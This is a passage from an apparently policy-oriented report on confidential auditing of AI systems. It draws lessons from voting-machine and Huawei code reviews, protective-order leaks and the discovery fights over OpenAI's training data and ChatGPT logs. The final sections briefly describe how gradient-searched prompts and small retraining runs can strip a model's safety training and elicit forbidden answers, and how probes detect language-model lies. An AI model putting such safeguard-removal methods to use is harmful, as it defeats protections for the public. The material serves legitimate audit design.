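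Bowen published the code reviews on August 2 and withdrew the approvals the next day, then reapproved most of the systems with conditions. According to Nextgov's *Studies find coding flaws persist* (2008), five of the eight manufacturers had not submitted code in time, four of them because they did not plan to operate in California after the end of the year. Schneier, in *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, worried that refusing to cooperate carried no penalty. He then added in an update that Bowen had withdrawn approval from a system used in Los Angeles County because its maker, ES&S, had not complied with the review.

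### Was it the same program?

Inspectors who read a product's code may learn little about the product if it runs different code. Britain faced this problem with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. Huawei's British subsidiary owned the centre in Banbury that evaluated Huawei's products, and a government-led board oversaw the work, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019).

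Because the centre's staff generally needed a very high level of security clearance, The Shape of Code's *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019) asks whether the real purpose was to find flaws that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, could use for spying. The post offers no evidence for this, but any company would want a written ban on such use before admitting inspectors with ties to an intelligence agency.

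In 2019, the board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security but did not attribute them to Chinese state interference, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). The next year, the board described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, according to Converge Digest's *UK's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation*.

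The board also could not confirm that the source code Huawei supplied for review matched the software in British networks. A network device runs a binary, the machine-readable file that a program called a compiler produces from source code. Inspectors can check for a match by compiling the source themselves, much as slot-machine laboratories do. But a different compiler version or setting, or even a date stamped into the file, can make two binaries from identical source differ. A mismatch therefore neither proves tampering nor rules it out. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* points out that Huawei could in principle have supplied a clean version for review and installed another with a hidden way in.

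The remedy is a repeatable build, which produces the same binary from the same source every time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wanted one for every Huawei product in the country, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported progress on matching binaries to source during 2020, but no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software engineering and security. Even with a permanent centre and annual reports, the check that binaries matched their source took years to develop.

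Mismatched versions can cause problems without deceit. In the Pickett case, the technology group Upturn pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used against him was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited. New Jersey's Supreme Court had dealt with this risk in the Alcotest case by ordering that only Draeger be able to change the software and that every printout show the version number. A version number would reveal an accidental mismatch, but an AI auditor who suspected deceit would need stronger proof that the deployed model used the weights they had inspected.

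## How do leaks and excessive secrecy happen?

Most leaks of secret documents under a protective order are accidental, often because someone preparing a public version fails to remove all the secret material. Deliberate leaks and thefts seem to be rarer but can do far more damage. Excessive secrecy, which keeps material from the public that it ought to see, is harder to count than leaks because nobody has to report it.

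### A missed footnote and 79 exhibits

The U.S. International Trade Commission issues orders that let trade lawyers read the figures of their clients' competitors, and it has reported yearly on breaches of those orders since 1991. Its *Summary of Commission Practice Relating to Administrative Protective Orders* (2022) describes ten completed investigations, the 2023 summary nine, and the 2024 summary four.

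In at least 15 of these 23 cases, someone put secret material in a public filing. The details are mundane:

- A paralegal hid confidential passages by turning the text white and converted the brief to a PDF, from which readers could still recover the words.
- Eighteen lawyers at one firm had a chance to spot a secret in a footnote before the firm filed the document, and all of them missed it.
- A legal team forgot to add "-C" to the numbers of confidential exhibits, so support staff filed 79 of them publicly. The exhibits stayed online for about 15 months, and the firm spent more than 1,000 hours dealing with the consequences.
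- A lawyer typed confidential company names into a time sheet, and the firm copied them onto its client's bill.

Only one case was partly deliberate. Three senior lawyers used secrets from a trade case in a related lawsuit while their firm was still negotiating permission to do so. The other side then refused to let them use a confidential exhibit. They told an associate to remove it, but the associate checked only the list of exhibits without opening the files, so the firm still published it.

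The Commission sent at least one private reprimand in 22 of the cases and only warning letters in the other case. It has the power to suspend people but suspended nobody.

The drop from ten cases to four doesn't show that lawyers became more careful. The summaries leave out some breaches that the Commission's administrative law judges handle, and nobody can calculate a breach rate without knowing how many people had access. The counts also include only leaks that someone noticed. In 13 of the 23 cases, the person who noticed was outside the firm responsible for the leak, and was usually a lawyer for another party.

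### Two hundred readers of an expert report

One bad redaction can spread confidential information widely. When Apple sued Samsung over smartphone patents and designs, Apple had to hand over its patent licences with Nokia, Ericsson and other companies. The protective order kept the terms from Samsung's own staff, but Samsung's damages expert, David Teece, could discuss them in his report.

In late March 2012, a junior associate working late at Samsung's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, failed to remove all the licence terms from a copy of the report, according to the ABA Journal. The firm put that copy on a file server and emailed more than 90 Samsung employees instructions for opening it. By December, more than 200 people had received the terms without authorisation, according to Crowell & Moring's *Protecting Confidential Information*.

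The following June, a Samsung licensing executive met Nokia's head of intellectual property and quoted the terms of Nokia's licence with Apple. Fortune's *Samsung faces sanctions over latest dirty trick in Apple case* (2013) reports that the executive said outside lawyers had supplied the terms. Fortune's *Judge sanction for Samsung's leak of Apple secrets is public shaming* (2014) reports that he also said "all information leaks".

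Samsung later suggested that the executive might have read the terms in the news, guessed them or learned them from another law firm's memo. The law firm Finnegan explains that the court found each explanation weak but was still not persuaded that Samsung had used the leaked report in its negotiations. The court declined to punish the associate's original mistake, but it treated each later distribution to an unauthorised person as a separate violation. This makes sense because every sender had a new chance to check the document.

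Judge Paul Grewal imposed sanctions in *Order Granting Motion for Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2014). He decided that public findings of wrongdoing and payment of the other side's costs were sufficient. Samsung and Quinn Emanuel had to pay about $1.15 million to Nokia and $890,000 to Apple. By 2015, the history of the violations filled nearly 1,000 entries in the case record (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2015).

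Grewal had written earlier that "confidential information remains confidential because counsel and clients alike follow court orders". An AI auditor could obey every rule of a secure review room and still cause a leak like this one when writing the report. The auditor should therefore write the public version as a new document and have someone who did not write it compare it with the secret version.

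### Thieves in the court's own files

A secret can leak to an outsider even when every judge and lawyer follows the rules. US federal courts keep sealed filings in an electronic case management system that hackers have attacked repeatedly. After an intrusion was discovered in 2020, the courts announced new protections for their most sensitive documents (U.S. Courts, *Judiciary Addresses Cybersecurity Breach*, 2021). In August 2025, they disclosed further "sophisticated and persistent" attacks (U.S. Courts, *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary's Case Management System*, 2025).

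Bloomberg News' *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (2025) describes a breach of US courts, based on a report about it and two unnamed people. The attackers used stolen login details and a weakness in an outdated server, had access for several years, and searched specifically for sealed records. The two people said investigators had found evidence of a Russian state-sponsored group.

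US Senator Wyden (2025) complained to the Chief Justice that the courts had no binding minimum security standards. Federal agencies have had to require a second proof of identity at login since 2015, but the courts did not plan to finish introducing one until the end of 2025. Wyden is a harsh critic, but the judge who chairs the courts' technology committee had also told Congress that the software was outdated and needed replacing.

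Some courts went back to paper filings. Bloomberg Law's *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases* (2025) counted at least 14 courts that changed their procedures for sensitive documents that year, including one in Florida that required hard copies of sealed criminal filings. In September, more than 20 courts said that people could still file sealed documents electronically but not view them electronically, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri (2025) told users to email the court for access. The judiciary has since moved up the schedule for its replacement case system by two to three years, and Bloomberg Law's *US Courts Speed Up Plans for New Case System After Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that six trial courts would begin testing parts of it in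 2026.

The reported targets were mostly criminal and national security files, but the same system holds sealed company documents. A court that supervises an AI audit should keep model weights and dangerous test results out of its filing system. A judge who has to see them can go to the secure room.

### What an expert cannot hand back

An honest expert can also leak a secret by reusing confidential material in later work. In one of the Commission's 2022 cases, an expert put a sentence from a confidential ruling into six reports for unrelated lawsuits. Two months later, a lawyer noticed that the sentence did not appear in the public version of the ruling. In a 2023 case, a lawyer who had never signed the protective order found a confidential document that the firm should have destroyed, and used it as a template in another investigation.

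People caught these leaks because the exact words reappeared. If the expert had carried over only an idea, there would probably have been nothing to find, and the expert might not have remembered its source. Searching bags and destroying notes won't prevent this kind of leak. The available precautions are to let fewer people read the secret and to limit what they work on next. The Commission's application form, revised in July 2024, now requires trade lawyers to list other disputes they are handling that involve the same information.

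### Forty people at half a percent each

Each additional inspector adds some risk of a leak. If each of n people independently leaks with probability p, the probability that at least one leaks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The leak rates below are hypothetical, since no source gives a real one for AI auditors.

| People with access | Chance of a leak at 0.5% each | Chance of a leak at 0.25% each |
|---|---|---|
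| 5 | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 40 | 18.2% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 22.1% |

If 40 people each have a 0.5 percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18 percent. Halving the number of people reduces the risk about as much as halving each person's chance of leaking, and it is much easier to verify. Across ten audits of that size, the chance of at least one leak rises to about 87 percent.

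The formula treats all leaks alike, although a company name left on a bill does far less harm than stolen model weights. It also assumes that each person's chance of leaking is independent of the others'. If all 40 people use the same badly protected server, one theft exposes everything, and removing half of them makes little difference.

Extra reviewers don't always make independent mistakes either. If each of the 18 lawyers who missed the footnote had an independent 50 percent chance of overlooking it, all 18 would miss it only about once in 262,000 filings. More likely, they relied on one another or the passage did not look secret to any of them. A nineteenth lawyer probably wouldn't have helped much. A program that compared the public version with a list of protected phrases might have caught the footnote.

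### When the loss is larger than the inspector

The threat of a penalty is a weaker deterrent when people cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986.

Suppose a leak of model weights would cost a company $1 billion, and an inspector has $500,000 in savings and future earnings to lose. A $10,000 precaution that cut the chance of a leak by one percentage point would save the company $10 million on average. But it would save the inspector at most $5,000, and less if the inspector had a good chance of never being caught. An inspector who cared only about money would skip it. These figures are also invented, but even if the true loss were a tenth as large, the precaution would save the company $1 million on average.

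For most inspectors, the threat of jail or a ruined career is a deterrent on top of the risk of losing their savings. Making the inspector's employer liable, or requiring insurance, would put more money at stake. None of this would deter a foreign government that stole the inspector's password. For the most valuable secrets, making copying difficult is safer than relying on punishment afterward.

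### Marking everything secret

A "blanket" protective order postpones arguments over labels, which gives the holder good reason to label too much. Sorting a million pages carefully is expensive, and missing one page might destroy a trade secret, while an unnecessary label usually does the holder no harm. The inspecting side has a similar reason to redact too much. The Commission sent letters to all 18 lawyers who missed the footnote, but its summaries don't mention anyone getting a letter for redacting harmless text.

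The opposing party can challenge a confidentiality label, but usually has no reason to. Its lawyers can already read the document, and only the public would gain from removing the label.

The law becomes stricter once a document enters the court record. The leading case in the western United States is *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2006. A police detective had sued over alleged retaliation for reporting misconduct, and a newspaper wanted the sealed filings. The Ninth Circuit upheld an order that opened much of the record, and explained what a party must show to keep a filing sealed:

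- For a motion that could decide the case, the party needs "compelling reasons" backed by specific facts. Protecting a trade secret can qualify, but avoiding embarrassment or further lawsuits cannot.
- For a lesser motion, such as a dispute over what the parties must hand over, "good cause" is enough.

An existing blanket order does not satisfy the first test, because the judge who signed it never considered the individual document. Since the Ninth Circuit's 2016 decision in *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler Group*, the stricter test has applied whenever a motion is more than tangentially related to the merits of the case.

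Neither test helps the public see documents that the parties exchange but never file. An alarming safety report might stay in a lawyer's files until the case settles and the lawyer destroys it.

### The Zyprexa documents

Eli Lilly, the maker of the antipsychotic drug Zyprexa, faced thousands of claims that the drug caused diabetes and other harm. The federal court in Brooklyn had put the company's internal documents under a protective order. David Egilman, a doctor working as an expert for the people suing Lilly, thought the public should see them.

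The order allowed someone who received a subpoena for the documents to comply after giving Lilly a reasonable chance to object. James Gottstein, an Alaska lawyer who campaigned against forced psychiatric treatment, subpoenaed Egilman for the documents in an unrelated case. Egilman told Lilly about the subpoena but began sending the documents before the delivery date Lilly had been given. Gottstein passed them to *The New York Times* and others. In December 2006 the newspaper reported that Lilly had played down the drug's links to weight gain and high blood sugar. Lilly replied that the documents gave a misleading picture.

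In February 2007, Judge Jack Weinstein found that Egilman, Gottstein and the reporter had conspired to get around the order. He ordered Gottstein and several other recipients to return the documents, but declined to extend the ban to websites because they had already spread too widely for that to help. Egilman later paid Lilly $100,000 to settle its claims against him. In 2009, Lilly pleaded guilty to illegally promoting Zyprexa for unapproved uses and agreed to pay about $1.4 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

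Informing the public about the risks was arguably good, but the leak was a bad way to do it, because one expert chose which documents to release and companies could reasonably cite the episode when they next resisted sharing their files. The Trade Commission's rules now require anyone bound by one of its protective orders in a patent-type import case to immediately report any subpoena for the protected material. An AI audit would need the same rule, along with a lawful way for inspectors to warn someone about a serious danger, so that they don't have to choose between staying silent and breaching confidentiality.

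### What Reuters counted, and the case for broad orders

Zyprexa was not an isolated case. Reuters' 2019 investigation *Hidden Injustice* examined the 115 biggest defective-product cases that federal courts had grouped together over the previous 20 years. In about half of them, judges had let the parties seal evidence about public health and safety. Those cases included nearly 250,000 individual lawsuits over deaths and injuries. In 85 percent of the cases with such evidence under seal, the judges had given no explanation.

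Sealed evidence can concern a danger without proving it, so the count does not mean that half of these products were unsafe. The missing explanations are more worrying, because when both sides agree to secrecy, nobody in the courtroom argues for the people still using the product, and a busy judge can easily sign whatever the lawyers propose.

Defenders of broad orders argue that the alternative would be slower and might reveal less. If a company has 100,000 relevant documents and the lawyers spend ten minutes arguing about each one, that takes almost 17,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work, before anyone has studied the evidence. With a blanket order, the company can hand over everything at once and argue later about the few hundred documents that matter. Reagan noted that parties also hand over more under such orders, so without them some of the sealed evidence that Reuters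 counted might never have reached the injured people's lawyers.

This is a good argument for letting inspectors in quickly under broad terms, but a much weaker one for keeping their findings secret afterwards. Under the *Kamakana* rule, the holder can freely label documents confidential at first but has to justify the secrecy once someone relies on them in court. A private AI audit has no court filing to trigger that requirement, so its redactions would need an expiry date, like the one at the Patent Trial and Appeal Board.

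## What happened when courts opened AI training data and user logs?

Authors and news publishers suing AI developers for copyright infringement have used court orders to obtain training data, source code and millions of users' conversations. These disputes are the closest there has been to a trial run for confidential AI auditing. The best-documented group is in Manhattan, where the courts combined a dozen suits against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in April 2025. Judge Sidney Stein has to decide whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, which needs no licence. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups in November and has yet to rule.

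### The room in San Francisco

OpenAI first let outsiders see its training data under a 2024 agreement with Paul Tremblay, Sarah Silverman and other authors who had sued it in California. Futurism describes the terms, and Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a magistrate judge adopted them as an order. Microsoft accepted a more detailed version in the New York news cases, set out in *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York.

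| Clause | OpenAI, authors' case, 2024 | Microsoft, news cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters | A secure room at a location Microsoft chooses, on five days' notice |
| Computer | No internet or shared network | A secured laptop; with notice, search programs can run day and night |
| Devices | No outside electronics | No phones, cameras or drives, but a private room with internet access nearby |
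| Notes | Allowed | Kept on a separate computer and copied out under supervision at the end of the day |
| Copying | Forbidden | Limited extracts for court papers, which Microsoft must supply or contest within seven business days |
| People | Identification, visitor log, non-disclosure agreement | The same, with names sent five business days ahead |

Most of this comes from ordinary source-code orders, but training data is far too large to read like code. Two of Microsoft's terms address this by allowing searches to run overnight and letting inspectors write down statistics, such as the number of matches, but not the data itself. An expert could therefore record that a novel appears 14 times in the collection without copying any of its text. A safety auditor would need the same kind of count to check whether a model had trained on the answers to its own tests.

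### Search results on someone else's machine

The news publishers had more trouble searching OpenAI's training data. In September 2024, the company told the court that it had no tools for searching the data efficiently. It offered a "sandbox", a tightly controlled environment in San Francisco where the publishers could search the data themselves. In a later motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and complained that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches that were still running.

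That November, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. The publishers' lawyers said at the time that they had no reason to think this was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a settings change that the publishers had requested. The publishers then spent three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

An accident like this is a predictable risk when inspectors must keep all their work on the inspected company's equipment. An AI audit agreement should give the auditor a backup that the company cannot alter, perhaps encrypted with the auditor's key or held by a neutral custodian.

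### A dataset leaves the room

In January 2025, less than four months after adopting its inspection protocol, the California court ordered OpenAI to give the authors' lawyers a complete copy of a dataset called English Colang. OpenAI had used the dataset to train GPT-4, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). OpenAI had offered only the documents longer than 20,000 words, and warned that a full copy would be stored on a less secure system. The court told both sides to file an updated security protocol under seal, and let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical details out of the public record.

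Sealing the protocol makes sense because it could help someone steal the data. But sealing it also prevents people who design AI audits from copying the terms under which a frontier developer's training data left the company's premises.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another authors' suit, the court ordered Meta to disclose more of the datasets it had used to fine-tune its Llama models, but refused to require the raw data because of its size. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a suit by music publishers, the court ordered Anthropic to produce 5 million records of users' prompts and the model's replies. None of these orders required a company to hand over a model's weights. Copyright claimants need the weights less than a safety auditor would, because they can look for copied text in the data and the replies.

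### Who counts as a competitor?

The New York court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025) lets each side in the news cases name up to five in-house lawyers to read the other side's "attorneys' eyes only" material. These lawyers cannot have a role in "Competitive or Editorial Decision-Making". The usual test, from the U.S. Steel case, covers only business decisions, but a newspaper could also use an AI company's secrets in an article.

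Microsoft agreed to an exception that lets four named people at *The New York Times*, including its publisher and chief executive, read Microsoft's restricted documents if these don't concern licensing deals. Contracts with third parties go into a stricter tier that in-house lawyers can't see without permission. The parties were evidently able to decide what each person may do with each kind of document, and AI companies could do the same with auditors.

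Parts of the rules for experts in the authors' New York cases are also worth copying. The court's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025), which the magistrate judge approved, defines a direct competitor as any company that develops AI models, tools or services to sell or offer to the public. The side hiring an expert must check whether the expert has worked or consulted for one. If not, its lawyers sign a declaration and need not identify the expert to the holder. If so, they must name the expert and explain the problem, and the holder has 10 days to ask the court to block access.

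An evaluator who had tested models for two AI companies would have to use the second route. That is still much better than an outright ban like the one in the California form.

### Conversations that users had deleted

The publishers also wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which record what users typed and what the chatbot replied, to see how often it repeated their articles. OpenAI was deleting some of these logs, partly because users had asked it to. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, ordered the company to keep all logs it would otherwise delete from then on (Wang (2025), in *Order*).

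OpenAI publicly attacked the order as a threat to privacy, but Stein upheld it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

The broad duty lasted about four and a half months. In October the court approved an agreement that ended it as of 26 September and excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025). Under the agreement itself, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), OpenAI still had to preserve logs from accounts linked to internet domains that the publishers had listed. An audit agreement could start with a similarly narrow duty, listing the records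 to keep before the auditor arrives so that nobody has to preserve everything in a hurry.

### Twenty million conversations

OpenAI had tens of billions of stored conversations. The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, then asked for 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The two sides then disputed whether OpenAI had agreed to hand over the whole sample or only the relevant conversations in it. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. Wang's *Order* pointed out that OpenAI had relied on the Anthropic case in arguing about how to draw the sample, but had not explained why that case's order to produce everything should not also apply.

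OpenAI (2025) objected that Anthropic had volunteered its full sample, so the court in that case never weighed the privacy of unwilling users. Its main arguments were:

- The users were not part of the lawsuit and had no chance to object.
- Removing names and contact details leaves the private things people write about their money, health or immigration status. In 2006, America Online released the searches of 650,000 anonymised users, and *Times* reporters identified one of them.
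- By the publishers' own estimate, only 0.001 to 0.006 percent of conversations were relevant to their claims. In a sample of 20 million, that is between 200 and 1,200.
- The *Times* had successfully resisted handing over its own staff's conversations with AI tools.

OpenAI proposed a narrower method. The parties would use keywords and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that a conversation shares with an article, and OpenAI would produce only the matching conversations. The parties would use classifiers, programs that sort conversations into categories, to learn how people used ChatGPT in general.

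Wang replied that the other conversations mattered too, because OpenAI's fair use defence depended partly on what people do with ChatGPT. According to National Law Review, Wang considered three safeguards sufficient: the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. The publishers had agreed that only their lawyers and expert analysts would see the logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*.

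Stein affirmed the order in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. OpenAI had cited a case about secretly recorded phone calls, but Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy because they had voluntarily given OpenAI their conversations. He added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome method.

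Sampling is the weakest of the three safeguards, since leaving out billions of conversations does not protect someone whose conversation is in the sample. The protective order does more because it limits what readers can do with a conversation, but it cannot stop them from reading it.

### A reading list of 167 years

One person reading a conversation every minute would need about 333,000 hours, or 167 years of full-time work, to read 20 million conversations. A minute is a low estimate, because one log can contain a long exchange.

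Software has to do the first pass through the logs because verbatim copying is too rare to find by reading at random. OpenAI's expert found 24 instances in the sample, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). At that rate, someone would have to read about 830,000 conversations to find one instance, which would take almost seven years.

Automated redaction can also ruin evidence. The sample OpenAI delivered in December 2025 contained more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, or roughly 1,000 per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable". A less redacted version arrived on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence and about 20 months after the publishers first asked for logs.

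An inspector's own AI tools could be more useful. Suppose a tool searches all 20 million conversations for signs of a type of misuse and wrongly flags one in every 1,000. One person could read the resulting 20,000 false alarms in about two months. The inspector would also have to plant known examples in the data to find out how many the tool misses.

Protective orders increasingly restrict the use of AI tools. In *Morgan v. V2X* (2026), where the plaintiff had no lawyer, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado barred both sides from putting confidential material into an AI tool unless the provider was contractually bound not to train on it, not to share it except as the service required, and to delete it on request. The judge recognised that this would rule out many cheap consumer products. The restriction is hardest on people who can't afford a business contract, who might include a small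 academic audit team.

AI audits are also difficult because the best tools come from the companies under audit and their competitors. An auditor who used Anthropic's model to search OpenAI's logs would be sending one developer's secrets to another, even if the contract banned training on the logs. Using OpenAI's own model would avoid this, but the audit would then rely on the audited company's product. An open-weight model running inside the secure room seems the best compromise, although it would probably be less capable.

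### Twenty-four matches, and a dispute about the sample

The two sides' experts roughly agreed on how often ChatGPT copied articles word for word. OpenAI's figure of 24 is a rate of 0.00012 percent. The experts for the *Times* and the Daily News newspapers calculated 0.00011 percent, according to OpenAI's brief as reported in PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. For the authors' books, OpenAI puts the rate at no more than 0.00007 percent and says usually a few dozen words were copied (MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026)).

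This is a good argument for giving opponents the same evidence, because they could stop arguing about a basic number. But a tiny rate can still mean a lot of copying. If this rate held across 10 billion conversations, about 12,000 instances would occur. The figure also does not count summaries and close paraphrases.

The News Plaintiffs argue that the sample is skewed. Of the conversations they had chosen, OpenAI replaced more than a million that had since been deleted and another 731,402 because of processing errors. At the average rate, these 1.7 million conversations would have contained about two verbatim copies. They would need about 12 times that rate to double the total of 24. That is possible if people deleted conversations to hide infringement, as Stein thought some might, but the replacements alone probably don't explain why the count is so low.

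The publishers have a stronger complaint about conversations in which ChatGPT looked up articles online before answering. They say the replacements left too few of these conversations, and that two other collections they obtained later contain none.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce those two collections, which held 78 million and 10 million conversations. At a minute each, they would take one full-time reader another 733 years to read. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that all the conversations dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to block the repetition of protected text, which makes them valuable evidence. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) adds that the parties were to settle the privacy terms in a confidential conference.

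The publishers accuse OpenAI of hiding this material. According to their motion, an internal effort called Project Giraffe had assembled the 78 million conversations and removed personal details by June 2023, before any of the publishers sued. They also say OpenAI had tools for searching its training data for their articles while it was telling the court that such searches were impractical. OpenAI had answered earlier that Giraffe addressed a different question, and that the conversations came from the same pool as the 20 million-conversation sample. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, on its website, OpenAI says it complied with the order to produce that sample.

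The motion is one side's account, but Wang had already found that OpenAI's witness was poorly prepared and that its lawyers' objections had obstructed the questioning. The witness had to testify again in April 2026. The next month, OpenAI said that the 78 million conversations had been on the publishers' inspection machine for over a year. If so, the publishers had spent months fighting for data they could already inspect. They could have learned it was there from an itemised index like the one the court required in *Vaughn v. Rosen*.

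The public copy of the sanctions motion blacks out many of the passages describing what OpenAI's internal tests did and found. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) is also redacted, and Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues stipulated sealing order* (2026) reports that the parties agreed on a procedure for keeping confidential passages out of their briefs. Readers can see the count of 24, which came from a sample chosen for the lawsuit, but not the results of the company's own tests.

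### When the auditor doesn't know what to search for

A publisher can search for matches by computer because it has the exact text of its articles, but a safety auditor rarely has a fixed text to look for. No particular string of words would show whether a chatbot has helped people plan violence or encouraged them in dangerous delusions. The auditor would have to search, read some of the results, notice unexpected patterns and search again.

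OpenAI's proposal to produce only the matches would suit a copyright audit quite well but a safety audit badly. If the company ran each search, the auditor would have to negotiate again to test every new idea, and the company would learn what the auditor suspected. The auditor therefore needs to run the searches, and Microsoft's terms on overnight access and recording statistics are a starting point.

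The privacy objection is stronger in a safety audit because the conversations that matter most may come from people in distress. Software could search all the conversations inside the secure room, while a few auditors read only those it flags and a small random sample of the rest to check for any it missed. Only counts and rewritten examples would leave the room.

Delay is a more serious obstacle. The publishers had asked for conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, and they received usable ones in January 2026. Getting them took repeated motions and hearings before a judge who could punish delay. An auditor with only a contract would have less power over a reluctant company.

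The auditor could save some of that time by questioning the engineers before searching. The publishers wrote to OpenAI about the Giraffe datasets in February 2025 and waited 14 months for a witness who could explain them.

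## Can model weights be examined in a secure room?

Unlike the copyright plaintiffs, a safety auditor often needs the weights themselves. A model can refuse every request for help with a weapon and still contain the knowledge needed to make one, and searching its training data won't show how much it has learned.

A secure review room can hold model weights as easily as source code, but reading them is almost useless, so the auditor has to run, probe and retrain the model there. The room needs powerful computers, and the auditor needs permission to use them. A rule like the one Cybergenetics proposed for TrueAllele, which barred the expert from running the code, would make the visit pointless.

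### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for letting auditors see more than a model's answers. Its argument refers to activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it handles an input, and gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the result.

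| Access | What the auditor gets | Questions it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Inputs and outputs | Does the product refuse common harmful requests? | Whether some untried input would get past the safeguards |
| Partial internals (grey-box) | Some inner data, such as word probabilities or a few layers of activations | Was the model close to giving a forbidden answer? Does its internal state differ when it lies? | Whether retraining would bring out a hidden ability |
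| Full weights (white-box) | Everything inside the model, and freedom to retrain it | What is the worst a determined attacker could make it do? | What the company knew, and why it built the model this way |
| Surrounding documents (outside-the-box) | Training data, code, settings, internal test results | Did the model train on the test answers? Did the company find the problem first? | How the model behaves now |

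Casper and colleagues add a fifth category, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy the weights. This access allows every white-box technique on their list. A secure room should provide it, because an auditor does not need their own copy of the weights.

### What queries miss

Queries can prove that a failure exists, but a finite number of them can't rule out all failures, because there are far too many possible inputs. An auditor with gradients can search better by using an algorithm to calculate which change to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer. The result is often a string of gibberish that no human tester would have typed.

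Queries to a finished product also test the model and its filters together. If a filter blocks the answer, the auditor doesn't learn what the model would have said. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about safeguards, and adds that limits on the number of queries can leave too few results for a statistically significant finding.

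Retraining a model shows how it behaves without its safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that retraining on a small number of harmful examples can undo a language model's safety training almost completely. This result matters most if the company lets customers retrain the model or if someone steals it.

Google took the opposite view in 2021, when it told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated, but their own survey gives it some support. People found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. An auditor limited to queries can use the same method. Casper and colleagues also accept that tools for interpreting a model's internals were immature in 2024.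 The better argument for white-box access is that it finds different failures, so an audit without it is known to be incomplete.

### How much access is enough?

A company deciding what to allow in the room will want to know how much each extra level of access improves the audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho measured this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026). They trained small neural networks, called probes, to stand in for the auditor, and varied how much access each probe had to a model's internals, how many queries it was trained on, and how large it was. They call probe size "compute", but it describes the auditor's analysis software, not the chips that run the audited model.

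| Audit task | Models audited | Gain from seeing more of the model | Gain from more queries or a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Error fell by 0.01–0.03 | Error fell by up to 0.10 with either |
| Spot a developer passing off the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Score rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Queries helped up to about 100 per model; probe size rarely helped |
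| Detect lies | Four language models of 24–72 billion parameters | The layer nearest the output added 0.13; each further layer added 0.01 or less | 3,000 transcripts instead of 100 added 0.17 without inner layers, 0.06 with them |

In the second and third tasks, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The differences make sense. Unequal treatment shows up in a model's outputs, so an auditor looking for it mostly needs more outputs. An auditor can't tell from a yes or no which input produced it, so a dishonest developer could fake that answer more easily than several layers of activations.

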